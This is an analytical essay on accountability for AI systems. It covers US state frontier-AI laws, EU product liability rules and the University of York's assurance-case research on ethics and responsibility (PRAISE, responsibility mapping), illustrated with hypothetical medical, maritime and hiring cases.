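Three American states have now passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced AI models. Porter and colleagues wrote their comment before any of these laws existed, so using its terms to classify the duties the laws impose is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is mostly easy because the comment lists audits and reporting obligations under explanation.

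*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the main duties of frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

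| Duty | Where | How it relates to explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | Sets out in advance how the developer intends to manage risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Gives an account after something has gone wrong |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Lets an outsider test the developer's account |
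| Protect whistleblowers | California | Helps others learn what the developer has left out |

Novelli and colleagues would call a published framework proactive accountability. It isn't an account of conduct in Bovens's sense, because the developer hasn't done anything yet. It becomes useful later, when an investigator can compare what the developer did with what it promised. It may also contain some of the reasons that Porter and colleagues want, if the developer explains why it considers a risk acceptable.

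Incident reports have a different strength because nobody has to ask for them. *Lifecycle answerability* proposes something similar for medical software, with fixed triggers that create duties even when no forum has convened. But that proposal also gives patients and clinicians standing to receive a response, whereas a report to a state agency doesn't by itself give an injured person anything.

None of the duties in the table makes a developer pay for harm. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. If the violation is a failure to report an incident, the fine punishes the failure to explain, so it enforces accountability(explanation) but compensates nobody. A developer that reports the incident on time has met its reporting duty, however bad the incident was, and anyone hurt by the incident must still bring a claim under the ordinary law of negligence or product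 liability.

That limit is not necessarily a fault in these laws. A timely report may prevent another accident, and an injured person's lawyer may find the published framework useful. But a developer does not answer for a harm just by filing the form.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has gone further towards compensation. An expert group advised the European Commission in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people or organisations could and should answer for the harm these systems cause, as *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) recounts. On 28 September 2022, six days after the comment appeared, the Commission proposed two directives on liability, only one of which was adopted.

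The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, remains in place. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury or certain other damage. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a date that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also gives. Products already on sale by then remain under the older rules.

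Strict liability here still requires some judgement about what ought to have happened. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the insulin case, the court would have to decide whether a dosing tool should prompt for confirmation when a patient's recorded weight suddenly doubles.

The directive also connects the two features of accountability more directly than the American laws do. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer that doesn't disclose evidence may therefore lose the case and owe the patient compensation, whereas the penalty for nondisclosure in New York may be a fine paid to the state.

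The directive could also make clinicians less of a liability sink. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage, so the developer could not reduce the patient's claim by blaming the doctor who accepted the dose. This won't help most of the British clinicians whom Lawton and colleagues had in mind, since the United Kingdom has left the EU.

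The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims depend on fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and formally withdrew it that October.

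The proposal's withdrawal matters most for harms that product liability doesn't cover. April, the applicant rejected by a biased hiring system, suffered no physical injury or property damage, and discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the revised directive. She would have to rely on other law, such as her country's rules against discrimination. The proposal would have made it easier for her to obtain evidence from the employer and to link the employer's fault to her rejection.

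## From the distinction to assurance cases and maps of responsibility

Courts and accident investigators ask for an account after something has gone wrong. In aviation, defence and offshore oil, engineers often have to give one before anyone may use a system. They write an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system has a certain property, usually safety, in a stated context. Several of the comment's authors have since tried to extend the method to ethics and responsibility.

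### How an assurance case works

Disasters helped spread the method. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to formally adopt safety cases, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2024) recount in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. A regulator or independent assessor typically reads the case before deciding whether to approve the system.

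The case starts with a top claim. The writers explain their strategy for supporting it with narrower sub-claims, each of which rests on further sub-claims or on evidence. They also have to state the context and their assumptions. For the insulin tool, the top claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for suggesting daily doses on one hospital's wards, and the strategy might be to consider every way a wrong dose could reach a patient. One sub-claim would be that the tool never acts on a weight in the wrong unit. The evidence might be a test report and a list of the scales that send data to the tool. If every scale on that list reports in kilograms, the case is out of date as soon as someone connects the ward's new scale.

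Porter and colleagues describe this support as defeasible, meaning that new facts can defeat it. An assurance case gives good reasons to believe the top claim but doesn't prove it.

Whoever puts forward such a case is explaining why it is right to use the system, which is close to what the 2022 comment calls a normative explanation. The word "acceptably" matters because a test report only describes how the tool behaved in tests, and somebody still has to argue that the remaining risk is worth taking. The engineers in the comment's emergency braking example would need such an argument to show that they had good reasons to fit the system. But the case justifies using a system in general, and can't explain why a particular doctor thought 77 units was right for a particular patient.

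Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that after an accident, lawyers can use the assurance case as evidence of how and where a risk turned into harm, and engineers can use it to show that they were diligent. A good explanation can therefore make its author less likely to be held liable. If the case is honest, this isn't the evasion that the comment warns about, because someone who took reasonable care shouldn't lose a negligence claim. Evidence of reasonable care won't help against strict liability, however, and it is hard to say what such care means for machine learning, since engineers have not yet agreed on good practice.

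### The York project

In November 2021 the University of York announced £700,000 for a 30-month project called Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. The same grant funded the 2022 comment. The university's announcement, *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021), describes three levels of work. Philosophers and lawyers would first clarify the concepts. The team would then adapt safety assurance methods to responsibility, and finally produce a practical method and test it in real-world case studies.

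The method was meant to trace responsibility and allocate it. The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* defines tracing as following a system's decision or its outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating means giving people their roles and working out in advance who would be legally liable and morally responsible for what. People using the method would be able to show that both had been done justifiably and completely.

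Ibrahim Habli, who led the project, told the podcast host Sean Riley in May 2023 (*AI & Taking Responsibility*) that the team was building "Assurance Cases for Responsibility". Habli reasoned that nobody can prove who is responsible, just as nobody can prove that a system is safe, but people can argue for an answer and show their evidence.

When the university announced the project, Habli said it was about "trust and transparency not blame". This is a sensible attitude for a safety engineer, but it's hard to work out who would be morally responsible for a death without discussing blame. Ten months later, Porter and colleagues warned in their comment that transparency can leave injured people without redress.

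### PRAISE and the missing principle

Porter, Habli, McDermid and their York colleague Marten Kaas submitted their paper on ethics assurance three months after the comment appeared, and published it online in 2023. Its template for assurance cases is called PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance". The top claim is that using a given system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. This is much the same test used in the comment for the engineers who fitted emergency braking.

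Four principles from medical ethics support the claim:

- Beneficence: the system should benefit the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it should not unduly limit their ability to live by their own reasons.
- Justice: the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy should be fairly distributed.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service. Passengers get cheaper and more convenient travel, pedestrians run some risk of injury and may appear on the cars' cameras, and human taxi drivers may lose their jobs. Under the principle of justice, no group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive compensation. Representatives of the groups then discuss the distribution and propose changes until everyone can accept it. Porter and colleagues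 suggest that an independent person, such as an ethicist, attend so that the most powerful groups don't simply get their way.

Transparency is a fifth, supporting principle, because nobody can check the other claims without information. It covers both the decisions people made about the system ("assurance transparency") and how the system works and why it produced an output ("machine transparency"). If the robo-taxis kept failing to hand over control to a human operator, investigators might examine their training data (machine transparency) and ask why somebody had altered it (assurance transparency). The comment similarly separates what XAI can show from the reasons that only people can give.

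PRAISE has no principle of responsibility. In a footnote, Porter and colleagues explain that responsibility was beyond the scope of their paper because it is a complex goal that needs distinct methods, particularly from law. They envisage a separate responsibility argument that could eventually connect to the PRAISE argument.

PRAISE therefore serves accountability(explanation) but not accountability(held responsible). Suppose a city publishes an excellent PRAISE case and a robo-taxi then breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian can read why the city considered the risk acceptable but can't find out from the case who will pay for the injury. The compensation that PRAISE requires is no substitute for that payment, because people receive it for bearing a risk, whether or not they are hurt.

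The omission also weakens the top claim. A pedestrian could reasonably reject a robo-taxi service if nobody would answer for injuries, so a case for ethical acceptability seems incomplete without the missing argument.

### Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O

*Unravelling responsibility for AI*, which four of the comment's six authors published with four others in 2025, supplies much of what that argument would need. Porter and colleagues analyse the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence, such as a death. They mark a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from a human's.

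They adapt four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and divide the moral sense in two. The last column of this table compares each sense with the 2022 comment.

| Sense | What it means | Closest feature in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the occurrence | Neither, though a causal explanation can establish it |
| Role | The actor's position carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | Neither, though it helps to show whom to ask |
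| Legal liability | The actor is open to punishment or an order to pay compensation | Held responsible, in the legal form |
| Moral attributability | The actor brought the occurrence about voluntarily and knowingly | Explanation |
| Moral accountability | The actor deserves blame or a similar response | Held responsible, in the moral form |

An AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it can't have duties, be liable or be morally responsible. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the overdose case, the set includes the scale that reported pounds, the software that assumed kilograms, the doctor's approval and the nurse's injections. Each was a cause, and the test doesn't rank them.

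Moral attributability has three conditions. The actor must have been a cause of the occurrence and must have been able in practice to choose otherwise. The third condition is that the actor did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Moral accountability also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people generally expect from one another.

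Porter and colleagues cite the comment when they write that attributability makes it reasonable to ask actors for their reasons. They don't match the other senses to the comment's two features, but liability and moral accountability clearly belong with being held responsible. The match isn't exact, because being held responsible is something other people do to an actor, whereas moral accountability is something the actor deserves. If the public wrongly blames an engineer for a crash, the engineer has been held responsible in the 2022 sense but isn't morally accountable in the 2025 sense. The new conditions help settle when it is fair to hold someone responsible, which the comment left open. However, the new definition of moral accountability leaves out praise, which the comment included.

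The 2025 paper also uses "sanction" for blame, punishment and even the payment of compensation. The comment had avoided the word partly because engineers might understand it too narrowly, and engineers are among the 2025 framework's intended readers.

Taken literally, the condition about ignorance excuses too much. The doctor who accepted 77 units didn't know that the dose was wrong, so the overdose wouldn't be attributable to the doctor, who then couldn't be morally accountable for it either. But a patient would blame the doctor for not checking. When Porter and colleagues apply the condition, they mostly ask what an actor could have foreseen. This test is better because it excuses people who couldn't have known, but not people who didn't bother to find out.

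Witnesses, such as the comment's employee giving evidence in court, are harder to place. In the 2025 framework, the people it's reasonable to ask for reasons are those who brought about the occurrence, and a witness may have had no part in it. One could point to the witness's legal duty to testify, but that duty makes the witness responsible for the testimony, not for the harm. The nurse in the overdose case is easier to place. The nurse gave the injections voluntarily, so the inquiry can ask about them, even though the overdose isn't attributable to the nurse, who couldn't have known that the dose was wrong.

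### The remote operator

Porter and colleagues apply the framework to a fictitious accident at sea. An operator on shore is controlling an uncrewed cargo ship and sees that it is going to hit another vessel. The connection fails before the operator can act. The ship switches to autonomous mode, but rain and a build-up of salt have degraded its cameras, and its collision-avoidance system can't identify the other vessel in time. Several members of the other vessel's crew die.

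The lost connection and the operator's resulting failure to send a signal are both part of the causal chain. Porter and colleagues assume that the operator has a legal duty to help prevent the collision, and they also hold that a role should be achievable in practice. Nobody can steer a ship remotely without a connection, so whoever designed the operator's job needed to plan for losing it.

The operator would be liable in negligence only if a court found a breach of duty, which seems unlikely if the operator was about to act when the connection failed. In the example, a lawyer instead wins a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer. Porter and colleagues say claimants may be tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person or company may be extremely complicated. So legal liability may partly depend on what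 is easiest to prove.

The missing signal isn't morally attributable to the operator, who had no control over it. But Porter and colleagues also ask whether the operator could have done something else, such as raising an alarm to warn the other crew. If so, and if not doing it breached a moral duty, the operator may be morally accountable for the deaths. This question is the most useful step in the example. It avoids clearing the operator just because they couldn't control the signal, or condemning them just because they were in charge of the ship.

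It also shows a difficulty with attributability. According to the 2025 paper, it is reasonable to ask for the operator's reasons because an occurrence is attributable to the operator. But investigators can't know whether the operator could have raised the alarm until they ask. In practice, the operator has to give an account before attributability is settled, which the comment's broader idea of explanation allows.

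### Trials on real systems

Some members of the York group have since moved closer to that idea. In 2024 Ryan and colleagues still described moral responsibility in terms of attributability and accountability. In a later white paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues call these concepts potentially "overly condemnatory and restrictive", partly because of discussions with safety practitioners, and use answerability instead. People are answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. This puts the explanation before the judgement, but it still excludes the witness, because on their account an answerable person must have made some causal contribution.

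Ryan and colleagues draw diagrams of who is responsible for what and propose including them as evidence in a safety case. They first map the planned roles and tasks. Then they add words such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient" to consider how each task might fail, and trace how that failure would affect everyone else.

One of their examples is an AI tool, still in development, that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of a complication such as a heart attack within six months. Among the patient records with demographic information, about twenty times as many came from patients with low deprivation as from those with high deprivation. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. The tool may therefore make more mistakes about poorer patients.

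It would be hard to blame anyone for this. Clinic staff collected the records to treat patients, not to train AI, and one missed blood test makes almost no difference to the whole database. Ryan and colleagues respond by giving the developer, who has the necessary skills, the new task of compensating for the bias. The developer then has to answer for any bias that remains, but may be able to justify it by showing that the team reduced it as far as possible and told clinicians about it. A clinician who follows a wrong prediction could still end up as a liability sink, but would at least know for which patients to doubt the tool.

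This example uses real data but hypothetical failures. Ryan and colleagues report positive initial feedback from experts and say that a trial on a real safety case would still be valuable.

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) gave PRAISE a more practical test by applying it to Dora, an automated system that telephones NHS patients, for example to check on them after cataract surgery. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of those no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Kaas and colleagues worked through the template in four workshops and found benefits for patients, clinicians, hospitals and Dora's developer, Ufonia.

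Kaas and colleagues were less sure about the clinicians. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little chance to refuse it. Dora can also call 80 patients at once, which saves a lot of time but means that clinicians can't step in during every call. Kaas and colleagues warned that frontline clinicians might still bear responsibility if something goes wrong. They suggested that hospitals should clarify who is responsible, and that hospitals or the developer could press for clearer legislation.

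So the template did reveal a problem about responsibility, in the form of an unfair risk to one group, though it has no principle for solving that problem. The finding is more credible because three of the study's six authors worked for Ufonia and had no obvious interest in raising the issue. But the results were interim, and the team still planned to include patient representatives and a wider range of frontline clinicians. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* web page now presents the study as its evaluation of the framework.

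Nobody appears to have published a full responsibility assurance case for a real system. The York researchers have produced definitions, diagrams and a method for applying them, but not the complete argument that Habli described in 2023. For the insulin tool, the top claim might be that the right people will answer for any harm it causes. The sub-claims would have to cover both features of accountability. Records of who approved each new scale could support a claim that somebody can explain an overdose. A claim that the patient will receive compensation would need different evidence, such as the hospital's insurance policy and its contract with the developer.

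The project's original aim of completeness may be unachievable in any case. Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to document and link every decision that could affect a complex system's safety. An allocation of responsibility agreed in advance also binds only the parties to it. The hospital and the developer can settle between themselves who bears the cost of an overdose, but the patient hasn't signed that contract and can still sue either of them.
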